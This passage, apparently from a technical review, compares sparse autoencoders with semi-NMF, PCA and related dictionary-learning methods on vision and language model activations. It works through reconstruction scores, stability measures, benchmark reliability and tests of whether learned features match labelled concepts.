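### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

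R² gives equal weight to errors of the same size, but those errors may affect the network differently. In the small example, the only error is in the first neuron, where −2 becomes 0. This does not change the next layer's output if that layer uses only the second neuron, but the output may be completely different if it depends on the sign of the first.

The functional test replaces the layer's activations with their reconstructions and runs the rest of the network. For an image classifier, one can count how many images it still classifies correctly. For a language model, the usual measure is the loss on predicting the next token. Baker and Li express the result as the fraction of loss recovered:

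$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{recon}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{orig}}}$$

The three losses come from running the model with the activations set to zero, replaced by their reconstructions, and left unchanged. If the losses are 11, 3.4 and 3, the fraction of loss recovered is (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 7.6/8, or 95%.

A loss increase of 0.4 is large for a language model, since Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 result shows that even a good reconstruction can raise the loss as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would. The percentage still looks high because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much. If replacing the activations with their mean gave a loss of 7, using that as the baseline would lower the score to 90%. The increase in loss is easier to compare across papers that use the same model and text.

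Loss and accuracy can also miss changes that improve some predictions and worsen others. Korznikov and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which detects both kinds of change because it compares the model's full output probability distributions before and after the replacement.

The functional test sometimes ranks methods differently from NMSE. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level Bussmann and colleagues tested. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had the lower NMSE at all three levels, but its increase in the model's loss was smaller than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest level. A semi-NMF with a good R² might therefore still lose information that the network uses, and one with a worse R² might preserve it.

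### What a fair comparison has to match

Comparisons should match the L0 measured on the test data, which can differ from the training target. BatchTopK, for example, replaces its batch rule with a fixed threshold at test time so that each activation's code doesn't depend on the others. Benson and colleagues trained one such SAE with a target of 192 and measured an L0 of 185. Very different distributions can also have the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

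Dictionary size matters even at equal L0. A method with only 16 features uses the same 16 for every activation. Specifying which 16 of 1,024 features are active takes up to 116 bits, not including the code values, and L0 doesn't measure this information. Large dictionaries also have an advantage in tests that pick the best feature for each concept, because some of their tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this inflates the scores of SAEs with random dictionaries.

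An SAE's nominal size is misleading if many of its features are dead. Only 1,474 of the 8,192 features in Baker and Li's SAE were live, so they cut the SAE they compared it with down to its 1,474 most-used features.

Both methods should also use the same activations and preprocessing. Scaling every neuron to equal variance before fitting changes both the solution and R². In the small example, measuring the same errors after this scaling would give an R² of 0.900 instead of 0.857.

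Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Baker and Li compared two SAE training programs whose losses were mathematically identical, and the results differed until they matched five details, including the initial scale of the decoder and the distribution of its starting weights. With only the last details unmatched, SAEs from one program explained 82.8% of the variance and those from the other explained 84.6%, while changing the random seed shifted the figure by only about 0.1 percentage points. They tested a single small model, so the gaps may differ in size for other models. But when a heavily tuned SAE beats a semi-NMF run with default settings by two percentage points, tuning is a plausible explanation.

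Held-out data are especially important for semi-NMF, which can get a perfect score on its training data with only d + 1 features.

Comparisons also need to use the same method to find codes for held-out data, or at least state which methods were used, because a converged solver, a few solver steps and a fixed formula each give a different error. Running the same solver on both dictionaries compares only the dictionaries, while using each method's normal encoding procedure compares the complete methods.

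### A worked case: Earth embeddings

Benson and colleagues show how much these choices can matter. They measured how well several methods reconstruct Earth embeddings with about 16 active features per pixel. An Earth embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from satellite data to describe a place. They used two sets of these embeddings, AlphaEarth with 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel and Tessera with 128.

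| Method | Features to choose from | R² on AlphaEarth | R² on Tessera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMF | 16, the same for every pixel | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| PCA | 16, the same for every pixel | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| SAE with frozen random decoder | 1,024 | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| PCA, largest 16 codes for each pixel | 64 or 128 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | 0.973 | 0.919 |

The comparison between the SAE (0.973) and matrix factorisation (0.684) matches L0 but no other property of the dictionary. The factorisation had only 16 features in total, whereas the SAE could pick a different 16 out of 1,024 for every pixel, so the gap in scores is not a decisive win for the SAE.

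The baseline is ordinary NMF rather than semi-NMF. Earth embeddings contain negative numbers, so Benson and colleagues subtracted each dimension's minimum to make the data nonnegative before fitting. They encoded test pixels with ordinary least squares, which allows negative codes and so reconstructs at least as well as nonnegative codes would.

Semi-NMF with 16 features would not have done much better. It can't beat PCA with the same number of features, so it could reach about 0.696 at most, and the sign constraint and the shift explain very little of the gap. The study does not include a closer match for the SAE, which would be a semi-NMF with 1,024 features and a penalty strong enough to bring L0 down to 16.

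The frozen decoder shows how much of the gap comes from learning the features. This control is a BatchTopK SAE with the same size and sparsity as the real one, but its features are random directions and training changes only the encoder. On AlphaEarth it explains 77.5% of the variance, more than NMF or PCA, just by choosing suitable random directions for each pixel. Training the features as well reduces the unexplained variance from 22.5% to 2.7%, a factor of about eight.

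Choosing features separately for each pixel helps even more when the features are not random. Keeping the largest 16 of the 64 PCA codes for each pixel gives an R² of 0.88, which closes two thirds of the gap between ordinary PCA and the SAE. These codes can be negative, but adding the opposite of every direction to the dictionary makes them nonnegative without changing L0. A nonnegative code over 128 fixed features therefore closes most of the gap without a trained encoder or a dictionary of 1,024 features. Keeping 32 codes per pixel raises R² to 0.98, slightly above the SAE's score with 16, so the two methods would look equally good if their L0 were not reported.

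Random features are much less useful in larger spaces, where a random direction is rarely close to the data. On Tessera, the frozen decoder barely beats PCA. On OlmoEarth, which has 768 dimensions, it explains only 15% of the variance with 16 active features, against 30% for PCA and 65% for the trained SAE. Freezing the decoder has an intermediate effect in language models. Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder of an SAE with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, and its R² at an L0 of 160 fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

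Learning the features had much less effect on how specific they were. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature could detect. In a Matryoshka SAE, a BatchTopK variant that also trains its first features to reconstruct the data on their own, 88% of live features matched at most one group, compared with 89% with the frozen decoder. A feature that is active on 1 to 2% of pixels can hardly detect a common concept, so most features in both matched no group, and the count mainly measures sparsity.

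Another measure was how many of 159 land-cover and similar classes at least one feature could detect. The trained BatchTopK SAE detected 140 classes and the frozen one 129, but NMF with 64 features detected 139, and the 64 original dimensions detected 151. So by this measure, the SAE's much better reconstruction did not improve coverage.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Reconstruction scores do not show whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, explained about the same share of the variance but recovered 43% of the features.

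Tests of feature quality should fill this gap, but some are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for language models. Two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, delete selected features and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 features deleted, an SAE's scores on both tests fell the longer it had trained. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

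The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which measures how well known properties of a text can be predicted from a few codes. It uses 113 datasets, and a difference in accuracy of only about 0.004 to 0.008 between two single runs is likely to be real. For spurious correlation removal with 500 deleted features, the threshold is 0.086. Even the better tests were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs, and none separated them as clearly as the mean squared error did. Chanin trained four variants with three random seeds each, and on several tests the best variant was different for each seed.

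Stanford AI Lab reports that DB-KSVD, a fast version of a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with no trained encoder, is competitive with SAEs on six SAEBench metrics. This is useful evidence that a trained encoder isn't essential, but because the tests are noisy, it is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of dictionary are equally good.

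## Reconstruction and stability on large vision models

Fel and colleagues compared semi-NMF and convex-NMF with several kinds of SAE on three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT) and two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet50). They recorded the models' activations on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million photographs. DINOv2 produces a 14-by-14 grid of activations for each photograph, so one pass through ImageNet gives about 250 million activations. They trained the SAEs for 50 passes.

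They fitted semi-NMF by gradient descent with an L1 penalty. On four of the models, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error than semi-NMF and convex-NMF at the same number of active features.

Their main subject is a new design, the archetypal SAE (A-SAE), which has an ordinary SAE encoder but requires each feature to be a weighted average of activations, as in convex-NMF. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 K-means centres and averaged those. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each feature move a small distance from its average.

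### Reconstruction on DINOv2

The most detailed results are for DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 features and codes that are 90% zeros, so about 200 features are active per activation.

| Method | R² (%) | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 83.94 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 | 363 |
| TopK SAE | 89.52 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 | 372 |
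| JumpReLU SAE | 89.92 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 | 371 |
| RA-SAE | 89.34 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.89 | 310 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.43 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.38 | 186 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.48 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.65 | 289 |

Semi-NMF leaves 32.6% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE leaves 10.5%, so semi-NMF's error is about three times as large. The two methods are matched in dictionary size and sparsity, so this comparison is much fairer than comparing 16 features with 1,024.

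But semi-NMF should be able to explain much more than 67% of the variance with 200 active features. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, PCA with 192 components explained 84%. Semi-NMF can always match PCA with one extra feature, so 193 features would reach 84%, and a dictionary of 2,000 could contain those 193 and leave the rest unused. The two papers' preprocessing and R² formulas may differ, but probably not by enough to account for 17 percentage points.

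The shortfall therefore seems to come mostly from the fitting. The L1 penalty shrinks the codes, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since the ReLU SAE has one too and still reaches 84%. Gradient descent may also have stopped at a poor solution. The 6.4% of semi-NMF features that were dead are too few to matter much.

### What the stability score measures

To measure stability, one fits the same method twice, scales every feature to length one, and pairs each feature of one dictionary with a different feature of the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible:

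$$\text{stability}(Z, Z') = \max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i \cdot z'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here π is a one-to-one pairing of features between runs, and an assignment algorithm can find the best one exactly. Suppose one run finds the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The best pairing matches the two copies of (0, 1), with a cosine of 1, and the other two features, with a cosine of 0.6. The stability is the mean of these cosines, 0.8.

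Fel and colleagues fitted each method four times with different random seeds. They take a stability score of around 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features reappear and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. The average alone can't confirm this, because the TopK SAE's score of 0.542 could also result from every feature turning by 57 degrees.

The lowest realistic score is slightly above zero, because the pairing matches directions that happen to be similar. Two sets of 2,000 unrelated random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score about 0.12.

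Researchers care about stability because a feature that appears in only one run may reflect the starting point of training rather than the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) provides some evidence that stability reflects what the network has learned. In SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, many features reappeared across seeds. SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights had almost no such features, although automatically written descriptions of their features still scored well.

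However, runs can score low even when they have found similar things. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE features cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across runs. Two runs can then agree on a subspace but choose different axes within it. Semi-NMF has the same freedom, since tilting one feature towards or away from another can leave the error unchanged. A stability of 0.925 is therefore surprising, and would suggest that the L1 penalty and the data together leave much less freedom than the factorisation alone.

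### Could near-duplicate features inflate the score?

Duplicates can raise the stability score without any new agreement between runs. If both runs in the small example contained three more copies of (0, 1), the score would rise from 0.8 to 0.92, although their only other feature would still differ.

The semi-NMF dictionary contains near-duplicates. Its coherence, the highest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its features, is 0.999. But 2,000 features form almost two million pairs, and a single pair of near-copies is enough to produce this value, so coherence doesn't measure how common duplicates are.

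The stable rank depends on all the features:

$$\text{stable rank}(Z) = \frac{\|Z\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. If the features have length one, the reciprocal of the stable rank is the average squared cosine between the features and the direction they share most strongly. A dictionary of identical features has a stable rank of 1, and one with features spread evenly over 768 dimensions has a stable rank of 768.

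The reciprocal of the stable rank is 1/5.38, or 0.186, for semi-NMF and 0.007 for the TopK SAE, so the semi-NMF features lean strongly towards a common direction. Fel and colleagues count a low stable rank as an advantage because it may mean that the features are organised around a few broader concepts. It may equally mean that the dictionary is redundant.

A common direction cannot by itself explain the high stability. If every feature in both runs had a squared cosine of 0.186 with the same direction, that direction would add 0.186 to the cosine of any pair, even an unrelated one. After removing that component from every feature and rescaling, the cosine between the runs' features would still have to be about 0.91 to produce the reported 0.925.

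Many copies of one feature cannot explain it either. At most 372 of the 2,000 features (18.6%) can be exact copies of one direction, because more would push the stable rank below 5.38. If all 372 matched perfectly, the other 1,628 would still need an average cosine of 0.91.

Several groups of copies could explain it, though. For example, a dictionary with five perpendicular directions, each copied 335 times, and 325 other features that point in unrelated directions would have a coherence of 1, a stable rank of about 6 and an effective rank of about 200. Both ranks measure how many directions a dictionary uses, but the effective rank gives more weight to the weaker ones because it is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to one. If the five groups reappeared in the next run and the other 325 features matched no better than those of the TopK SAE, the stability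 would be 0.926.

All four numbers are close to the ones reported for semi-NMF, so apart from five features that it keeps repeating, its features might be no more stable than a TopK SAE's. This dictionary is invented, and many others would fit the same numbers, including ones with few duplicates. To find out which kind semi-NMF learned, one could merge features with a cosine above 0.9 before pairing the dictionaries, or plot the cosines of the pairs instead of averaging them.

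Redundancy also fits with the poor reconstruction. A dictionary that captures only the strongest patterns in the data explains less of the variance, but different runs can more easily recover the same patterns. The RA-SAE complicates this explanation because it has a similar stable rank but explains 89% of the variance. Its effective rank is much higher, though, at 310 against 186, so it has more weak directions to fit the details.

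The shared direction appears to reduce negative interference, which is high when features that are often active together point in opposing directions and cancel. Fel and colleagues measure it at 0.005 for semi-NMF and 135.7 for the TopK SAE. Guo and Zhang's objection that semi-NMF features can offset one another therefore seems to matter little for this dictionary, though the measure also grows with the size of the codes.

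### Runs that start from the same features

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the high stability of the archetypal SAE. Each feature begins as one of the K-means centres, and every run uses the same centres, so two runs start training with identical dictionaries and differ only in their encoders. High agreement at the end may just mean that the features did not move far.

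Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features. To test for it, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on the language model Pythia-160M. Throughout training, they measured the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE's dictionary.

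The distance between two archetypal SAEs with the usual shared initialisation stayed at about zero throughout. With random initialisations, it began at about 0.88 and was still 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random initialisations reached 0.17. The archetypal constraint was supposed to improve convergence, but it slowed it.

They also separated the constraint from the start in DINOv2, using the public example notebook for archetypal SAEs. Converted from distances to similarities, the stabilities were:

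- 0.567 for a TopK SAE with random starts
- 0.757 for an archetypal SAE with the shared start
- 0.932 for a TopK SAE with the same shared start and no archetypal constraint

The shared start thus raised the stability of an ordinary SAE to about the level Fel and colleagues report for the RA-SAE, and adding the constraint lowered it. The constraint also reduced R² slightly, from 0.570 to 0.542. On Pythia-160M, the three stabilities ranked in the same order, and R² fell more, from 0.914 to 0.758.

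These experiments are small. The DINOv2 test used only photographs of rabbits, the language test used one layer of one model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the settings. The experiments do not settle whether the constraint has other benefits, but they do establish that the published comparison gave archetypal SAEs an advantage that the ordinary SAEs lacked.

Their other objection is that cosine similarity can make features look alike even when they represent different things. This can happen when activations lie far from the origin, because vectors near the activations' mean all point in roughly the same direction. The K-means centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.298 with one another, which fell to about zero once the mean was subtracted. Fel and colleagues report a standardisation step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the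 public notebook or in the software library that accompanies the paper.

### Whether the critique reaches semi-NMF

Brzozowski and Chung did not test semi-NMF, and the argument about starting points probably does not fully apply to it. The best available evidence is the documentation of Overcomplete, the library in question. The Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* describes a program that starts with random codes and calculates the first dictionary from them by matrix inversion. Different seeds should then give different starting dictionaries, so any agreement between the final dictionaries would be real convergence.

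This evidence is weak because the same page has the sign constraint reversed, with nonnegative features and unrestricted codes. The random starts may also be less independent than they look. If the activations have a nonzero mean and the random codes are all positive, the least-squares calculation gives every feature a component along that mean in every run.

The objection to cosine similarity applies to semi-NMF, but the stable rank shows that a shared direction can't account for much of the score.

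Semi-NMF features also show little sign of staying close to the data. Fel and colleagues measured how far each feature is from the most similar activation, again by cosine distance. The average was 0.430 for semi-NMF, only slightly below the 0.451 of the ReLU SAE, whereas convex-NMF scored 0.087 and the RA-SAE 0.060. By this measure semi-NMF belongs with the ReLU SAE, although Fel and colleagues group it with the methods whose features are close to real data. Its large distance is unsurprising, since semi-NMF doesn't require features to resemble the data.

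### A second measurement of stability

Bağcı and colleagues, by contrast, mark semi-NMF as not stable and the archetypal SAE as stable in a table comparing the properties of several methods. Their measurements, which use the same kind of pairing, are less clear-cut. They fitted each learned method to DINOv2 three times, with the same data and different seeds, and removed dead features before pairing the rest. The table in this section shows their results alongside those of the other two papers.

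| Method | Fel and colleagues | Brzozowski and Chung | Bağcı and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | not tested | 0.773 |
| TopK SAE, random starts | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.812 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.927 (relaxed) | 0.757 | 0.869 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | not tested | 0.133 |

Semi-NMF is far more stable than the TopK SAE in one paper and slightly less stable in another. The label "not stable" also depends on the threshold, which Bağcı and colleagues do not give. Semi-NMF scored 0.773 in their tests, which is closer to the archetypal SAE's 0.869 than to the scores of most unstable SAEs, such as BatchTopK's 0.589.

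Several differences between the set-ups could have reversed the order. Bağcı and colleagues used 6,144 features instead of 2,000, and their TopK SAE had 20 active features per activation instead of about 200. They also used a smaller sample for semi-NMF, about 65 activations per feature, which could have lowered semi-NMF's stability. Neither paper varies these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which of them was responsible.

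The ReLU SAE's score changes even more than semi-NMF's, from 0.710 to 0.133. Two sets of 6,144 random directions would also score about 0.13, so its runs had essentially nothing in common. Other studies disagree about these designs too. Brzozowski and Chung describe one in which TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and another that found the opposite. They mention differences in the number of dead features as a possible reason.

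So stability depends on the dictionary size, sparsity, data and starting points as well as the method. For semi-NMF, both measurements are far above the level expected from unrelated directions, and Bağcı and colleagues varied the seed that controls the starting point. This is reasonable evidence that separate runs find some of the same features, though duplicates could have raised Bağcı and colleagues' score as well. Whether semi-NMF is generally more stable than an SAE remains without good evidence from these results.

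### Recovering objects from collages

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on images whose contents they knew. They used the image generator Midjourney to create 12 sets of objects, such as gems, birds or watches, with 9 to 20 objects in each set. For each set they made 4,000 collages of four different objects, half for training and half for testing.

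A vision model turned each collage into a single activation, and every method learned a dictionary with as many features as there were objects. For each object, the test tries every feature i and a range of thresholds in the rule "the object is present if the code of feature i is above the threshold", and keeps the best accuracy. It then averages these accuracies over the objects and the 12 sets.

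| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 0.7678 | 0.7624 | 0.7684 | 0.7702 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.7645 | 0.7582 | 0.7639 | 0.7634 |
| TopK SAE | 0.8135 | 0.8150 | 0.8289 | 0.8328 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.8297 | 0.8327 | 0.8358 | 0.8423 |
| A-SAE | 0.9482 | 0.9631 | 0.9602 | 0.9615 |

An accuracy of 83% sounds good, but most objects are missing from most collages. With c objects in a set, a rule that always answers "absent" is wrong only for the four objects in each collage, so its average accuracy is

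$$1 - \frac{4}{c}.$$

This is 0.56 for 9 objects, 0.76 for 17 and 0.80 for 20. The rule is also available to every method, because no code exceeds the highest threshold.

Fel and colleagues give only the range of object counts, but their scores allow an estimate for each set. No method should score noticeably below the always-absent rule, so the lowest score on each set puts an upper limit on its number of objects. For the bird collages, the lowest score is 0.7647, exactly what the rule would get with 17 objects. If each set has as many objects as its lowest score allows, the rule averages about 0.75 over the 12 sets.

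K-means and convex-NMF therefore did hardly better than a rule that ignores the image. Semi-NMF's score on DINOv2 is equivalent to finding about 31% of the objects with no false alarms, compared with 24% for the TopK SAE and 79% for the A-SAE. Neither semi-NMF nor the TopK SAE learned a separate feature for most objects.

Semi-NMF's lead over the TopK SAE is small but fairly consistent. It scored higher on 11 of the 12 sets with DINOv2, and in 38 of the 48 combinations of set and model. The models all processed the same collages, so the 48 comparisons are not independent, and the reported scores don't include variation between seeds. Still, these results give no evidence that the SAE's trained encoder helped it find the objects, even though SAEs reconstruct ImageNet activations much better. The dictionaries in this test had at most 20 features, so the result may not hold for overcomplete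 ones.

The A-SAE's much higher score is harder to explain. Requiring features to be averages of activations is not enough, because convex-NMF imposes the same requirement and scored close to the always-absent rule. The requirement could still help, since the average of all collages that contain a particular gem leans towards that gem. Starting from K-means centres, as the A-SAE does, is not enough either, judging by the score of K-means itself. Combining these with a trained encoder must matter somehow, but no one has yet repeated the test with the parts separated, as Brzozowski and Chung did for stability.

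## Whether semi-NMF features match recognisable concepts in images

In Fel and colleagues' collages, semi-NMF found the objects slightly more often than a TopK SAE, but those dictionaries had at most 20 features. Two other papers test larger dictionaries on ordinary photographs, and their main results favour different methods. Beattie and colleagues find that SAE features match labelled classes such as "person" or "toilet" much better than semi-NMF features do. Bağcı and colleagues report that, on one vision model, AI judges rated semi-NMF's features as more coherent than those of any SAE.

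### Searching for labelled classes

Beattie and colleagues fitted K-means, PCA, semi-NMF and a ReLU SAE to activations from DINOv3, a vision transformer with 1,024-dimensional activations, using ImageNet photographs without their labels. They then ran DINOv3 on ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects and surfaces, so each image patch has one of 151 labels. If a feature responds to toilets and little else, the method has found that class without supervision.

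The researchers used labels to choose between fitted models. They picked the SAE settings and the layer that did best on ADE20K's training images, then reported scores on its validation images.

Three of their four scores start from a class and look for the feature that matches it best. For every pair of class and feature, they train a logistic probe, which predicts from that single code whether a patch belongs to the class. They keep the feature with the lowest loss and compare this loss, 𝓛, with the loss of a probe that knows only how common the class is:

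$$\text{probe } R = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_\pi}$$

Probe R is 0 for a feature that predicts nothing and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a class makes up 10% of patches, and a feature is active on 80% of the patches in the class and 2% of the others. The loss then falls from 0.325 to 0.143, so probe R is 0.56.

The second score, mean average precision (mAP), comes from ranking all the patches by the probe's output. For each patch of the right class, one computes the share of correct patches from the top of the ranking down to that patch. The average of these shares is the average precision. If a class has two patches, ranked first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores roughly the class's share of all patches, which averages about 0.007 over 151 classes. The third score, coverage, is the share of classes whose best feature has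 an average precision of at least 0.3.

Purity instead starts from a feature, takes the 16 patches that activate it most strongly, and measures how many of them share the most common label.

| Method | NMSE on ImageNet | L0 | Probe R | mAP | Purity | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
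| Semi-NMF | 0.298 | 256 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.166 | 379.2 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |

The SAE's mAP is two and a half times that of semi-NMF, and it covers 40 classes, compared with 12 for semi-NMF. The difference in purity is much smaller. K-means has the highest purity of the four methods but covers only four classes, so a dictionary can have very consistent features and still miss nearly all the annotated classes.

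Semi-NMF and PCA have almost the same error, as the SVD bounds would predict for 256 features. PCA does slightly better on probe R and mAP, and semi-NMF does clearly better on purity. The signs of the codes may explain both differences. A probe can give a PCA code a negative weight and so use whichever end of the direction fits the class, which in effect gives PCA 512 candidates. Purity depends only on the largest codes, and semi-NMF may do better there because it can only build activations by adding features.

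Semi-NMF looks better in the paper's example images than in the averages. Its best features for "person" and "toilet" respond to people and toilets, and Beattie and colleagues call it a strong baseline. PCA produced no recognisable toilet feature, and the best "person" cluster from K-means responds to roads.

### How much of the gap comes from the set-up

The SAE had 16,384 features and used about 379 of them per patch, while semi-NMF apparently had 256 and used them all. So the two methods differ in dictionary size, number of active features and sparsity penalty, as well as in the encoder.

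The extra active features explain part of the difference in error. PCA with all 1,024 components would reconstruct DINOv3's activations exactly, and each added component reduces the error by less than the one before. PCA's NMSE with 379 components would therefore be at most about 0.24, and semi-NMF could match that with one more feature. Matching L0 would remove at least 0.05 of the 0.13 gap in NMSE between semi-NMF and the SAE, provided the fitting algorithm found a good solution.

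The best SAE in Beattie and colleagues' paper, which combines the TopK rule with Matryoshka training, beats semi-NMF on both error and sparsity, with an NMSE of 0.207 and 64 active features. Their statement that SAEs "do not improve upon normalized MSE and sparsity" is reasonable for the ReLU SAE, which has a lower error than semi-NMF but a higher L0, but it doesn't hold for this one. Recording which 64 of the 16,384 features are active takes about 600 bits per patch, but semi-NMF has to record 192 more code values. At 8 bits per value, the SAE's code would take about 1,110 bits and semi-NMF's 2,048.

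The same SAE had an mAP of 0.389 and covered 87 classes. Reconstruction can't be the main reason, because a Matryoshka SAE without the TopK rule left 59% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as semi-NMF, and still matched classes well. It used only 6.5 features per patch, but its mAP was 0.319 and it covered 68 classes.

Dictionary size is a more plausible reason. With 256 features that all contribute to every patch, semi-NMF has little room for a feature devoted to chandeliers. A large dictionary isn't enough by itself, since K-means also had 16,384 centres and did worst, but its clusters are too small to match whole classes. A typical cluster contains one patch in 16,384 and a typical class about one in 151, so a single cluster can cover only about 1% of a class. The small size of the clusters would also explain why they are so pure.

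The missing experiment is a semi-NMF with 16,384 features and an L1 penalty strong enough to bring L0 down to 64. It looks practical with the batch method Beattie and colleagues already use, because the larger of the method's two running totals would have 268 million entries and take up about 1.1 gigabytes in single precision. The ADE20K results are good evidence that a large sparse dictionary matches labelled classes better than a small dense one. Until someone runs the experiment, they are weak evidence that a trained encoder is responsible for the better match.

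The choice of network can matter more than either. When Beattie and colleagues applied their best SAE recipe to another vision model, Perception Encoder, the NMSE was only 0.120, but mAP fell from 0.389 to 0.110, close to semi-NMF's score on DINOv3. Depth matters too, since a Matryoshka SAE on layer 14 of DINOv3's 24 layers had an mAP of 0.076, less than semi-NMF's 0.088, while the same kind of SAE on the last layer reached 0.319. When a paper reports that SAE features closely match known classes, much of the match may therefore come from the choice of model and layer, and only a baseline fitted to the same layer of the same model can separate that effect from the SAE's contribution.

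The paper also looks for fish body parts and the markings that distinguish butterflies that mimic each other, but those tests compare only SAEs.

### Judging features by their strongest images

Bağcı and colleagues propose DUNE, a method that splits a neuron into subunits whose activations sum exactly to the neuron's own. They compare it with 11 alternatives: the unmodified neurons, PCA, semi-NMF, seven kinds of SAE (one of which encodes by matching pursuit), and a transcoder (an SAE-like network that predicts a layer's output from its input).

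Their main tests use the last layer of DINOv2 and the same dictionary sizes as their stability test, with 6,144 features for semi-NMF and the SAEs. Most of the SAEs were set to about 20 active features per activation, but the archetypal SAE was allowed about 614. This semi-NMF is very different from the one in the ADE20K test because it has 24 times as many features and an L1 penalty that favours using few of them.

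The semi-NMF "encoder" seems to be a solver rather than a fixed formula. The paper describes a frozen encoder and dictionary, but its notes on computing time describe a repeated search for the codes that best reconstruct each new image's activation. The paper's timing for semi-NMF covers only the final multiplication by the dictionary, not this search, so it is a poor guide to how long semi-NMF takes. The matching-pursuit SAE took 1,083 milliseconds per batch of 256 images, and the TopK SAE took 416.

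To score coherence, Bağcı and colleagues use three AI models that can read both images and text (Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3) as judges. Each judge compares two grids, each showing the nine ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate one feature, and picks the grid that better captures a single nameable concept. The concept may be a kind of object, a colour, a texture, a material or a shape. The researchers drew 50 features per method from each of three fits, compared every pair of methods, and repeated each comparison with the grids swapped. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the majority of judges chose its feature. The paper's LLM Rank orders the methods by win rate.

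The paper also scores coherence without judges, using the image model CLIP to convert each of a feature's 30 strongest images into a vector. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. Polysemanticity is how far apart the clusters are when the vectors are sorted into two, so a lower score is better.

| Method on DINOv2 | Win rate (%) | Clarity | Polysemanticity | R² (%) | Accuracy (%) |
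| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-NMF | 78.1 | 55.9 | 21.7 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| DUNE | 66.9 | 68.0 | 15.1 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 57.0 | 65.5 | 15.0 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8 | 64.8 | 15.5 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| PCA | 53.9 | 62.8 | 23.5 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| TopK SAE | 47.4 | 61.4 | 17.0 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
| Unmodified neurons | 42.8 | 59.9 | 23.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| ReLU SAE | 35.3 | 54.8 | 22.9 | 47.8 | 77.6 |

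The judges ranked semi-NMF first of the 12 methods and the TopK SAE eighth. Semi-NMF's lead is large, but the paper's 95% interval of 76.7% to 79.5% is too narrow, because it comes from resampling comparisons and all of semi-NMF's comparisons use the same 150 features. In the worst case, where each feature wins or loses all its comparisons, semi-NMF's lead over DUNE would be only about two standard errors, but its lead over the best SAE would still be about four.

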